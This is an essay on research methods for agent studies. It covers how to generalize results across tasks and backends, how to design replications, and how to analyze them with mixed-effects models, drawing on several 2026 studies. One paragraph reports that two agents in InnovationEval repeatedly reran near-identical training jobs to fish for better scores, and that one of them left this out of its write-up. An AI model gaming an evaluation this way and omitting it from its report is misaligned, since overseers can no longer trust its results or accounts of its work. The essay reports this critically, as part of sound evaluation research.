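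Experimenters may also want to know whether something can happen, rather than whether it usually does, or to show that an effect appears even under conditions that should prevent it. Mook argued that none of these aims requires the laboratory to resemble the outside world. He accepted that external validity matters when the aim is to estimate how common something is or to predict behavior in a particular place.

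An agent's success is more informative when it was achieved under unfavorable conditions. If a weak model with a small budget completes a task, a strong model with a large budget probably could too. A newer model can still do worse for reasons unrelated to capability, as when Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the TasteVal tasks. A failure is more informative when everything favored the agent.

Mook's defense doesn't cover most of the conclusions people want to draw from agent studies, though. "Teams work better than lone agents" and "this model is a capable researcher" are predictions about other tasks, and Mook agreed that external validity matters for such predictions.

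### Using a known mechanism

A result from one setting can sometimes support a prediction about another, if researchers know what the effect depends on. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out the conditions for this in a series of papers from 2011 onward, and called the property transportability. In their method, the researcher draws a diagram of causes and effects and marks every variable that may behave differently in the new setting. The diagram then shows whether the available data can correct for those differences.

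In the simplest case, one measured characteristic z, fixed before the treatment, accounts for every difference between the settings that affects the outcome. Then

average gain in the new setting = Σ (gain in the study at z) × (share of z in the new setting)

where the sum runs over all values of z.

Suppose an agent finds a change to a search program that raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on short queries and 2 points on long ones. If 80% of the study's queries are short, the average gain is 8.4 points. A company with only 30% short queries can calculate its expected gain as 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, without repeating the experiment. But the calculation fails if the company's queries also differ in another way that affects the gain, such as their language, and the error won't be apparent from the result.

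The study must also contain every value of z that occurs in the new setting. A study with a single configuration has one backend, one budget and one value of each task characteristic, such as whether the task has an automatic score, so it provides no gains at other values to put into the formula. Researchers can adjust its result for a different mix of test cases, because characteristics such as query length vary within one task, but they cannot adjust it for a different kind of task.

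Outside knowledge of the mechanism can fill part of this gap, as with the weak-to-strong method that depended on the student's untrained answers.

### Three ways to organize agents on one training script

In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026) drew general design guidelines from one task. They adapted Karpathy's training script to a smaller GPU and compared three ways of organizing agents, all running on Zhipu's GLM models.

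The lone agent proposes one change per round and trains the model with it. In the subagent system, three workers each propose and train a change separately, and if more than one change helps, a coordinator tries to merge the helpful ones. In the agent team, three specialists take turns editing a shared copy of the script, for a total of six turns, before a single training job. If the job crashes, an engineer agent tries to repair the code. Every training job lasts 300 seconds in one experiment and 600 seconds in another.

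With 300 seconds per job, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the team found three. The lone agent improved at first and then stalled. The subagents' code also failed least often, but their ideas were repetitive. Over several rounds, they kept shrinking the same part of the network, from 4 times the model's width to 0.75 times. The team made more varied changes, such as one that altered the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and the embeddings together.

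Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars, so the seven-to-three split compares a single run of each system. If each of the ten improvements were independent and equally likely to come from either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The evidence is weaker still because each improvement builds on the ones before it. The count also doesn't measure the size of each improvement, and shrinking one layer in several steps adds several improvements to the total.

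The workers and the team also did different amounts of training in the same number of rounds. Three workers can run up to 150 training jobs in 50 rounds, which takes 12.5 hours at 300 seconds each, and merged versions add a few more. The team normally runs at most one job per round, or about four hours in total. The workers' seven improvements in 150 jobs is a rate of 4.7%, and the team's three in 50 is 6%, so the team may have done at least as well per job. The team also used six turns of model calls to prepare each job, which the time limit did not include. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and track proposals and total training time as well as rounds, but the guidelines omit this qualification.

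| Guideline | What the data support |
|---|---|
| Use subagents for broad, shallow searches under strict time limits | In one run on this script, subagents found more improvements than a team in the same number of rounds, with up to about three times as many training jobs |
| Use a team for complex changes to the architecture when there is more compute | The team proposed changes to several parts of the network at once. Shen and colleagues tested no complex task and no training job longer than ten minutes |
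| Expect a team's code to break more often | The team's code failed more often than the subagents' code, for a reason that could apply elsewhere |
| Build systems that choose between subagents and a team according to the task | This is an idea worth testing. Shen and colleagues did not build such a system |

The paper presents its results as a comparison of ways of collaborating and makes no claim about the best achievable performance. That caveat is sensible, but it doesn't address the reliability of the comparison itself, which most needs repeated runs.

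The guideline about fragile code is the easiest to apply elsewhere, because Shen and colleagues suggest a mechanism: errors accumulate when several agents edit the same file in turn. Suppose each edit breaks the program with probability q, and later edits don't repair it. After six edits, it still works with probability

(1 − q)^6

If q, the chance that an edit breaks the program, is 10%, the program works 90% of the time after one edit and 53% after six. If q is 1%, it works 99% of the time after one edit and 94% after six. On these invented numbers, a model that programs better than GLM would nearly eliminate the team's disadvantage. Anyone considering a team could estimate q for their own model and code from a few hundred edits, without running a research project. The claim that teams are better at deep changes can't be checked in a similar way, because nobody knows what that advantage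 would depend on.

### Why a failure is harder to generalize

An agent succeeds only if the model can do the work, the scaffold lets it use that ability, the budget is large enough, the question has an answer the agent can reach, and the graders recognize a good answer. A success shows that all of these conditions held, whereas a failure shows only that at least one did not.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look poor. IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports an example from ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games they must figure out as they play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old messages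 instead, the same model scored 38.3% with a sixth of the output. With only the first result, it would have been natural to attribute the low score to the model.

Agents may also leave resources unused. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) had agents learn an automated judge's preferences from a limited budget of scores. The agents did better with larger budgets, but by default they didn't make full use of their budget. Claude Fable 5 led at the smaller budgets but didn't improve at the largest, where it ended up near the level of Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that fails with a large budget may therefore have used only a small part of it.

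An agent may fail because the study happened to choose an unproductive research question. Experts abandon many research ideas after months of work, and an agent that fails on one of those ideas has done no worse than they did.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and had the paper's own authors grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders knew the question very well.

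The study took its research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tabular data, no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. The graders scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

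Although the study is negative overall, its two runs are enough to show that agents can do research without getting stuck in errors they can't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. People stepped in mainly for logistics, such as patching an OpenClaw bug. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck.

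The negative conclusion is harder to support. Kirgis and colleagues call their results early evidence that frontier models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". If Opus 4.8 succeeded on 90% of such questions, it would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so the study is strong evidence against a success rate that high. Their collaborators' median forecast for a "weak accept" or better was 30%. At that rate, two failures in a row would happen 49% of the time, so the two rejections are little evidence against the forecast.

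The logs are more informative than the grades. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no good detector of this kind existed. Both agents used less than half of their token budgets. More time alone would therefore probably not have made either project succeed, and Kirgis and colleagues agree.

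The scaffold remains a possible explanation. The OpenClaw bug reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and each reset lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the papers were about equally bad despite the different number of resets, but that comparison is weak with only one run on each question. The rules also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report finding nothing, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results.

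The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the question their own way, so they might have been too harsh. Since the scores were 1 and 2, harsh grading seems unlikely to have changed the verdict. A bigger problem is that nobody gave a human researcher the same questions and six days to answer them, while the human authors had worked on them for months.

The conclusion closest to the data is that Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw did not write an acceptable paper on either of two questions in six days. The paper's subtitle, "Early evidence from two case studies", is closer to the data than *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the title of an essay about the study by two members of the team.

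### What the second backend adds

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, under the same limits on time and model spending. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

The repeat makes it less likely that the OpenClaw bug or some quirk of Opus 4.8 caused the original failure. How much less depends on how often another backend would have succeeded. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two explanations: a defect of the first backend, or a difficulty that every current backend shares. If the defect was to blame, a different backend might succeed half the time. After a second failure, the probability of the defect falls from 1/2 to

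(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The repeated failure is useful but modest evidence, and a success would have been far more decisive. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, a different result would have been hard to attribute to either one. This matters less here because the agent still failed after both changes.

The second backend can't show whether the question was unlucky, because it worked on the same one. Nobody repeated the personas question in Codex.

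How closely the failures matched across the two backends also depends partly on how they are described. Kirgis and colleagues list poor resource management among the failures that recurred, but the OpenClaw agents left most of their money unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. A larger budget might have helped Sol but would not have helped the OpenClaw agents. Sol also found a real dataset with a distribution shift, whereas the other agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. There is therefore clearer evidence that the outcome carried over to the second backend than that the reasons for it did.

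### Fifteen percent of one human-made gain

In InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, agents look for a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they haven't seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training.

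The 15% fairly describes Sol's result but is a poor estimate of how agents compare with researchers. SDPO is in the literature because it worked. Researchers presumably tried many other ideas that failed and were never published. So comparing an agent's result with SDPO is a little like comparing an ordinary run with the best of k. An average researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of 100%.

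Fable 5's failure in InnovationEval is also hard to interpret because it may reflect a deliberate restriction more than the model's underlying ability. Kirgis and colleagues, who wanted to test the same model, note that Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Sol's result doesn't have this problem, but it covers only one backend and one technique.

Owen and Bye also tested agents under much more favorable conditions. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate experiment Fable 5 received its text. None matched the original score. Of the two that had probably seen the paper in training, Astra came closer, by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. These failures are more informative than the main one because the difficulty of having the idea can't explain them. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck.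 The 15% therefore doesn't measure inventiveness alone, since an agent that had thought of SDPO might still have scored below 100%.

Owen and Bye answer their title question with "not yet", which is better supported than the small sample suggests. Automating AI research would require agents to handle ordinary research projects reliably, so one clear failure on an ordinary project counts against the claim that they already do. Owen and Bye also say that AI is "far from" automating AI research, but testing one technique gives little evidence of how far away automation is. They add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that they plan to expand the test.

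The agents' honesty differed between the two negative studies. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reran nearly identical training jobs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own. But when Sol worked on the TabPFN question, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, possibly because its task there was to write a paper rather than raise a score. Each study shows that the behavior it observed can occur, but reading only one would give a misleading picture of how Sol behaves in general.

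### A study that limits its own claims

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, a study of telecom support tickets, states its limits more openly than most. It reports eight campaigns in which agents tried to improve a program that finds the document resolving a given problem. The campaigns varied in the backend, the number of agents, and whether the agents received a description of the techniques in the company's best system. The score is the share of queries for which the program's top result is correct.

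| Agents | Backend | Told about the best system | Experiments | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Cursor | No | 33 | 0.274 |
| One | Cursor | Yes | 17 | 0.343 |
| One | Claude | No | 9 | 0.338 |
| One | GPT-OSS | No | 12 | 0.335 |
| One | GPT-OSS | Yes | 13 | 0.324 |
| Several | GPT-OSS | No | 4 | 0.204 |
| Several | Cursor | No | 132 | 0.265 |
| Several | Claude | Yes | 18 | 0.240 |

According to the limitations section, the effects of the backend, the number of agents and the extra information are hard to separate because the campaigns were not a controlled experiment. The section describes the agents' preference for small adjustments as an observation from this case, not a general property of research agents. It adds that newer agents may not need the human direction that these agents did.

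Other parts of the paper make stronger claims. The abstract recommends that people and agents work together "for best results in ML research", and the results section concludes that neither the backend nor the number of agents had much effect.

A claim that the number of agents has no effect needs as much support as a claim that it has one, and the scores in the table suggest an effect. Every lone agent scored higher than every group. If the number of agents made no difference, a complete separation in either direction would happen by chance in only 1 of 28 cases. But this doesn't show that lone agents are better, because they started from a different text-encoding model (MPNet) than the groups did (MiniLM), and that difference alone could account for the gap.

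The two lone Cursor campaigns give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Only one of the two agents was told about the company's best system, and it never used that information, so most of the difference between 0.274 and 0.343 is probably ordinary variation between runs. That difference, 0.069, is larger than the gap between the lone Claude agent and either lone GPT-OSS agent. The data are therefore compatible with either no difference between backends or a fairly large one.

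The most striking observation supports a firmer conclusion. None of the agents tried re-ranking the results, combining several models or generating extra training data, although the company's best system does all three and the agents in three of the campaigns had a description of it. This refutes the idea that describing a good technique is enough for an agent to try it. It doesn't show how often agents ignore such advice, because zero out of three campaigns gives a 95% interval of 0% to 71% for the share that would follow it.

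## How to design a replication across tasks and backends

The eight telecom campaigns changed several conditions at once, without a planned pattern. A replication can vary as many conditions and still separate their effects if the researchers choose in advance which combinations to run.

### The claim and its range

Designing a replication starts with the claim, because the claim determines what the study has to vary. "Teams beat lone agents" is too vague to test. A testable version is that a team of four scores higher on average than a lone agent with the same number of tokens, on tasks that involve training a small model on one GPU, when both use coding agents on sale in late 2026 and have eight hours per run. The claim should also include the smallest advantage that would matter, since a gain of 0.01 may not be worth the trouble of running a team.

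The next step is to list the facets: the task, model, scaffold, reasoning effort, budget, prompt, starting program, hardware and so on. Researchers can either vary a facet or hold it constant and limit the claim to that setting. They have to hold most facets constant, because ten facets with two settings each make 1,024 combinations. The facets worth varying are those that the claim covers and that could plausibly change the gain. The scaffold is an obvious candidate, because a scaffold that handles long histories badly may handicap a lone agent more than four agents that each do part of the work.

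Hardy and colleagues recommend much the same order for agent benchmarks. Evaluators should decide what a ranking should mean, find out which source of uncertainty limits it, and only then add more tasks or scaffolds.

### Sampling the tasks

Researchers should define the task population precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new task belongs to it. They can then list every suitable task they can find and draw from the list at random. With 60 tasks in four families, for example, they might draw two from each family. Random drawing prevents them from choosing, perhaps without noticing, the tasks that suit teams, although the result is a random sample of the list and not of all research.

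If there is no good list, choosing tasks by a fixed rule also limits the researchers' freedom. Zhang and colleagues took the three problems with the most submissions, as of a given date, from a collection of GPU programming tasks. They also avoided tasks that agents finish too easily. On one popular problem, packing 26 circles, four methods came within 0.000000001 of one another after only five million tokens, so the problem could hardly show which was best. A team study should also check for tasks that are too easy, but with a system that is neither the team nor the lone agent, because dropping the tasks on which the lone agent does well would favor the team.

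With only one task, readers may not be able to tell what the study measured. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) makes this point about psychology experiments that use a single picture or story. If the only task is to speed up four separate programs, a team may win because its members can work in parallel. That result would show a benefit of dividing labor, but would be little evidence about whether agents benefit from sharing ideas.

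Data Colada, a blog about research methods, complains that papers on this subject ask for dozens or even hundreds of stimuli but barely discuss how to choose them. It prioritizes internal validity, meaning that the stimuli should have their effect for the reason the researchers think. The complaint seems fair, and random sampling doesn't address it. Matched tasks could address it, for example the same training problem with five-minute experiments and with one-hour experiments. If the team's advantage disappears in one version, the researchers learn something about its cause. A study of eight tasks has room for only one or two such pairs, and the two tasks in a pair should not count as independent draws in the average.

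A replication should mostly use new tasks. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that replicators should draw a new but comparable sample of stimuli, and often a larger one, just as they draw a new sample of participants. Running the original task is still useful because it shows whether the first result reproduces at all. But the average across tasks should exclude it, since a team's earlier success on that task is the reason it is in the study.

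### Choosing backends and budgets

Running Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex is a good way to test whether a gain holds across the tools people use, but it can't show whether a difference comes from the model or the scaffold. Adding both models in a third scaffold, such as OpenHands, makes four backends, so the two models can be compared in the same scaffold and each model can be compared across two scaffolds. Li and colleagues similarly tested some of their models in other scaffolds after their main comparison in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code gave steadier results in their makers' own scaffolds, but their best scores and the order of the models hardly changed.

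Testing backends that closely resemble each other adds little to a replication. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested several models in two scaffolds and eight research environments, and found that performance depended mainly on the model. But both scaffolds were simple, general-purpose loops. The scaffold might explain more of the difference in performance if the comparison were between Codex and a system that starts every job with a fresh context.

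A replication needs two or three compute budgets that are far apart, such as 2, 8 and 32 hours, because the ranking of systems can change with the budget. Zhang and colleagues found such a change on four large software projects. Their system trailed the best rival on every project at 175 million tokens and led on every project at 700 million. On a project to rewrite Dart software in Haskell, it scored 15.4 against the best rival's 26.7 at the smaller budget, and 45.3 against 38.6 at the larger one. Each system had only one run per project, but the reversal occurred on all four.

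The figures for the smaller budget came from an earlier point in the same runs, so they required no extra runs. Any study can do this by recording the best score so far at fixed intervals. A few runs should also have the smaller budget from the start, in case agents plan differently under it.

### Crossed, nested and fractional grids

After choosing the tasks and backends, the researchers have to decide which combinations to run. The table shows three ways to combine six tasks with three backends. Both systems, the team and the lone agent, run in every combination.

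| Task | Crossed: backends | Fractional: backends | Nested: backends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| D | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| F | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| Combinations | 18 | 12 | 6 |

In the crossed grid, every backend attempts the same tasks, so differences between tasks can't be mistaken for differences between backends. In the nested grid, each backend has its own tasks. If teams gain more with backend 1 in the nested grid, the reason may be that its tasks, A and B, suit teams.

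The fractional grid leaves out a third of the combinations, but any two backends still share two tasks. Researchers can predict the missing results if the effects of task and backend are roughly additive, which is less certain for small differences. The grid must also stay connected, meaning that a chain of shared tasks links every backend to every other. In the data from Hardy and colleagues, one scaffold links eight benchmarks and another links the ninth to the rest. They warn that a statistical model with prior assumptions will produce estimates even for disconnected parts of a grid, although the data can't support those estimates.

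Nested designs do have an advantage in statistical power. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, compare designs in which people respond to sampled stimuli such as words or faces. For the same number of responses per person, a nested design is always more powerful than the matching crossed one, because it uses more stimuli. The same holds for agents, with tasks in place of stimuli. The table assumes three backends and 48 runs per system, with two runs for each combination of task and backend. It uses the standard deviations from the earlier example: 0.10 for tasks, 0.08 for backends, 0.05 for their interaction and 0.10 for runs.

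| Design | Tasks to prepare | Standard error of the average gain | Standard error of a difference in gain between two backends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 8 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Fractional | 12 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| Nested | 24 | 0.055 | 0.075 |

The nested design measures the average gain slightly better, but it needs three times as many tasks and measures differences between backends less well. Psychologists can often find more words easily, but somebody has to build and check each research task, so crossed or fractional designs are usually better for agent studies.

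### When the task and the backend change together

The smallest replication that changes both the task and the backend uses one new task and one new backend. If a study found a gain of 0.20 on task A with backend 1, and a replication found a gain of 0.05 on task B with backend 2, there would be at least four possible explanations for the difference.

| What reduced the gain | A with 1 | A with 2 | B with 1 | B with 2 |
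|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The backend | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Half the task, half the backend | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Only this combination | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All four explanations predict the same values in the first and last columns, the only ones anyone has measured. More runs there would make the estimates of 0.20 and 0.05 more precise but wouldn't favor any explanation. Running A with 2 would distinguish between the first two explanations, but ruling out the last one also requires running B with 1.

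Even the full square needs many runs to detect an interaction. The interaction is the gain for A with 1 minus the gain for A with 2, minus the same difference for B. In the last row of the table, it is −0.15. With ten runs per system in each combination, or 80 runs in all, its standard error is 0.089, so an interaction of this size would be only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

Changing the task and the backend at once still makes sense for a researcher who expects the gain to survive, because the design is poor only at explaining a failure to replicate. If the gain had stayed at 0.20, two runs of the comparison would have been encouraging evidence that it holds across both changes, unless their effects happened to cancel out.

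*AutoScientists* changed only the backend on a task about predicting a heart-related side effect of drugs, running its teams three times with Claude Code and three times with Codex. On a different task, about mutations in the coronavirus spike protein, three teams averaged 0.838 and three lone agents averaged 0.809, a gap of about seven standard errors. The teams and lone agents had the same starting program, computing time and number of experiments.

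Combining the two tests would mean running teams and lone agents with both backends on both tasks. The lone agents need to run with both backends because, if they do better with Codex than with Claude Code, the team's advantage shrinks even when the team scores the same with both.

### Dividing 48 runs

Each row uses the same four standard deviations and 48 runs per system in a crossed grid, so comparing the rows shows how much it matters how the runs are allocated.

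| Tasks | Backends | Runs per combination | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 0.104 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.062 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.053 |

For eight tasks and three backends, the variance is 0.0100/8 + 0.0064/3 + 0.0025/24 + 0.0200/48 = 0.0039. Backends contribute more than half of it and run-to-run variation about a tenth, so more repeats would barely reduce it.

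With only one backend, adding tasks beyond the 24 can't reduce the standard error below 0.08, the standard deviation between backends. Judd and colleagues describe the same limitation in psychology. If a study has few stimuli, adding participants raises its chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit, which can be far below 100%. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

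The researchers would not notice the ceiling in their own data. The variation in their gains between tasks would give a standard error of about 0.031, so the 24-task study would look twice as precise as the study with three backends, even though it is less precise for a claim about backends in general.

With only three backends, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between backends runs from about half to six times the estimate, even if the study measures the gain with each backend perfectly. The usual margin of about two standard errors is therefore too narrow. A standard correction widens the margin to 2.8 standard errors for this design, or ±0.18, so a measured gain of 0.20 would have an interval of 0.02 to 0.38.

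Using more backends with fewer repeats is probably the best remedy. With eight tasks, six backends and one run per combination, the same correction gives a margin of only ±0.12. One run per combination can't separate luck from the interaction between task and backend. A fractional grid, in which each task runs with three of the six backends, twice each, can separate them, and the standard error is still 0.053. Installing another command-line tool is also usually much easier than building another task.

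If only three backends are available, the researchers can limit the claim to those three. The backend term then drops out of the standard error, which falls to 0.042, and the interval is 0.10 to 0.30. To keep the broader claim, they can show how the result depends on the unknown standard deviation across backends. A standard deviation of 0.04 gives a standard error of 0.048, 0.08 gives 0.062, and 0.16 gives 0.102. A Bayesian analysis does this more formally. Hardy and colleagues, for instance, used priors that keep the estimated variances from becoming extreme.

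These numbers are invented, and a real study should replace them with estimates from a pilot or earlier work. Two rules of thumb from Judd and colleagues apply more widely. Adding members to the facet with the larger variance usually helps most. If the variances are similar, it usually helps most to add to the facet with fewer members.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the main runs start, researchers should write down the main outcome, the number of runs, how they will treat crashes and what result would count against their claim. Otherwise they can choose among budgets, measures and subsets of tasks after seeing which ones favor their claim. Crashes caused by the agent should count as failures. If researchers exclude these crashes, an agent that often breaks its own code will look better than it is.

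Researchers should also set the test tasks aside before developing the agent team. They can adjust prompts, team size and time limits on other tasks, then freeze everything and run the test tasks. If someone changes a prompt because of what happened on a test task, that task becomes a development task.

The analysis should compare the two systems within each task. Suppose that differences in difficulty make average scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the team runs on eight tasks and the lone agent on eight others, difficulty alone gives the comparison a standard error of 0.15. If both run on the same eight tasks, difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

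A mixed-effects model does this comparison and estimates the variances at the same time. "Mixed" means that it contains a fixed effect, the average gain, as well as random effects, which vary across the sampled tasks and backends. The data file has one row per run, with the lone agent coded as −½ and the team as +½. Adapted from the general model that Judd and colleagues give, the formula in the statistical language R is

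score ~ system + (system | task) + (system | backend) + (system | task:backend)

The first term after the ~ sign is the average gain. The term (system | task) lets both the average score and the gain vary by task, and the other two terms do the same for backends and for combinations of task and backend. The last term requires at least two runs per combination. With few backends, the estimated backend variance may be zero, which usually means that there was too little data to estimate it, not that backends make no difference.

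For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, a generalized version of the model predicts the log-odds of passing. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards institute NIST. The models estimate the difficulty of each test item as well as the variances.

Leaving out the random effect for tasks commits the fixed-effect fallacy that Clark described. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) demonstrates the resulting bias with invented data and well-known experiments. Judd and colleagues add that specifying a crossed design as nested in the software can produce nearly the same bias.

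Resampling is a simpler way to get an interval. The researchers draw eight tasks at random from their eight, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the runs of each drawn task together, recalculate the average gain, and repeat this thousands of times. Resampling only the runs would treat the eight tasks as the whole population of tasks. Resampling three backends doesn't work well, because one draw in nine contains only a single backend, repeated three times.

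Whatever the model, the report should give the gain and the number of runs for every combination of task and backend. An average gain of 0.20 over three backends could come from gains of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.19, or from 0.45, 0.20 and −0.05, and the difference matters to anyone who uses the third backend.

### A worked design with 93 tasks

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) followed much of this procedure to test whether agents notice that a scientific model is wrong. In each task, an agent measures how a sample of unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent sees one heating experiment, can design up to four more, and fits a simulator to the results. It then reports each property with a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator lacks something that affects the real sample, such as a glued joint,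 so even a good fit can give a wrong answer.

Weston and colleagues generated the 93 tasks after finishing development and froze them before running any model on them. About 30% of the tasks have nothing wrong with them, so a model can't do well by treating every task as flawed. Nine models attempted every task three times with the same scaffold, prompt, tools and limits. On the 38 tasks with missing physics, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5.5.

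The study averaged each model's three runs on a task, compared two models' averages task by task, and resampled the tasks to get an interval. Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the main runs, so the study tested it on the same tasks under a plan written beforehand. Its score, which rewards narrow ranges that contain the truth, was 1.9 times better than Astra's, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7. Judging by the published variation between runs, an interval that accounted only for that variation would have been roughly 1.7 to 2.1.

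They also replicated one of their own findings. After seeing how Astra solved the test tasks, they wrote a hint describing its strategy, and the hint improved the scores of three Claude models by factors of 2.5, 1.6 and 1.8. Because they had based the hint on the test tasks, they tested it again on 63 new ones, which they generated after specifying the main outcome and what would count as success. On the new tasks, the factors were 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7. The one deviation they disclosed from the plan was that the generator failed to produce a suitable task in five cases.

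All the tasks in the replication concern heat conduction, and the new ones came from the same generator, so the results support a claim about other heated samples but not about chemistry or model training. Weston and colleagues argue that recognizing a wrong model is a general skill, and that staying in one domain let them know the exact truth and trace failures to their causes. The second argument is convincing, and the first is plausible but can only be tested in another domain.

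The researchers also used one scaffold and allowed four extra experiments. They think a larger allowance might widen the gap, because Astra always used all four while most other models stopped early.

The study did vary reasoning effort, and the ranking changed. Fable led Astra when both ran at their default settings, but there was no detectable difference between Fable at its default and Astra at its highest setting. Opus improved 28-fold at its second-highest setting. At its highest, 33 of its 198 runs reached the input-token limit without submitting an answer. When Weston and colleagues repeated those 33 runs with twice the limit, 22 submitted one.

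### Spending the money in stages

SciResearch-Eval cost about $3,000 because its runs are short. Li and colleagues' tasks last up to 12 hours, and their evaluation used about $100,000 of model time, including the experiments on scaffolds and on learning from experience. At their average prices, three runs on all 36 tasks cost about $9,700 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $420 with LongCat-2.0.

A laboratory can pay for the grid in stages, rather than committing to all of it at the start, and stop when the answer is clear. The table gives the costs of such a plan for the team and the lone agent. The plan starts with eight-hour overnight runs of autoresearch, at $24 of GPU time each plus tokens, and then moves to billion-token runs at about $1,100.

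| Stage | Combinations | Runs, both systems | Autoresearch nights | Billion-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The original one | 8 | $192 | $8,800 |
| Contrast | Three new ones | 24 | $576 | $26,400 |
| Grid | 24, from eight tasks and three backends | 96 | $2,304 | $105,600 |

The pilot measures how much runs vary, what they cost and how often they crash. The contrast stage adds one task and one backend, each as different as possible from the original, so that all four combinations of task and backend are tested. With four runs per system, the gain in each combination has a standard error of 0.07. That is precise enough to detect that a gain of 0.20 has probably vanished or reversed, but not that it has shrunk by a quarter. If the gain disappears with the new task but not with the new backend, the laboratory can spend its remaining money on more tasks, or stop and make a narrower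 claim.

The final estimate should use only the results from the grid. Researchers continue past the earlier stages only when the results look promising, so those results tend to be inflated by luck. The contrast task was also chosen for being extreme rather than at random.

Short runs can save money but miss effects that build up. Zhang and colleagues restarted runs from a saved state and tested the effect of letting their worker agents see one another's work. After another 100 million tokens, seeing one another's work had made the resulting program 5 to 11 processor cycles slower on average. In a full run of a billion tokens, the difference was 224 cycles, though there was only one such run. Running fewer tasks may therefore be safer than shortening every run.

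### If only one configuration is affordable

Some laboratories will still be able to pay for only one task and one backend. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes NIST's draft practices for benchmark evaluations as having three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. For a study with one configuration, the minimum to report across these stages is:

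- the claim, limited to this task, backend and budget
- how the researchers chose the task, which others they tried, and whether they used it while developing the method
- the data, the starting program and its score, and the scoring rule
- the exact model and scaffold versions, the reasoning setting, the prompts and the dates of the runs
- the limits on each system and what it actually used in tokens, GPU time, hours and experiments
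- the number of runs started, including those that crashed, restarted or broke the rules
- the final score of every run, and the best score so far at several points along the way
- the result of a simple baseline with the same budget, such as several short independent runs
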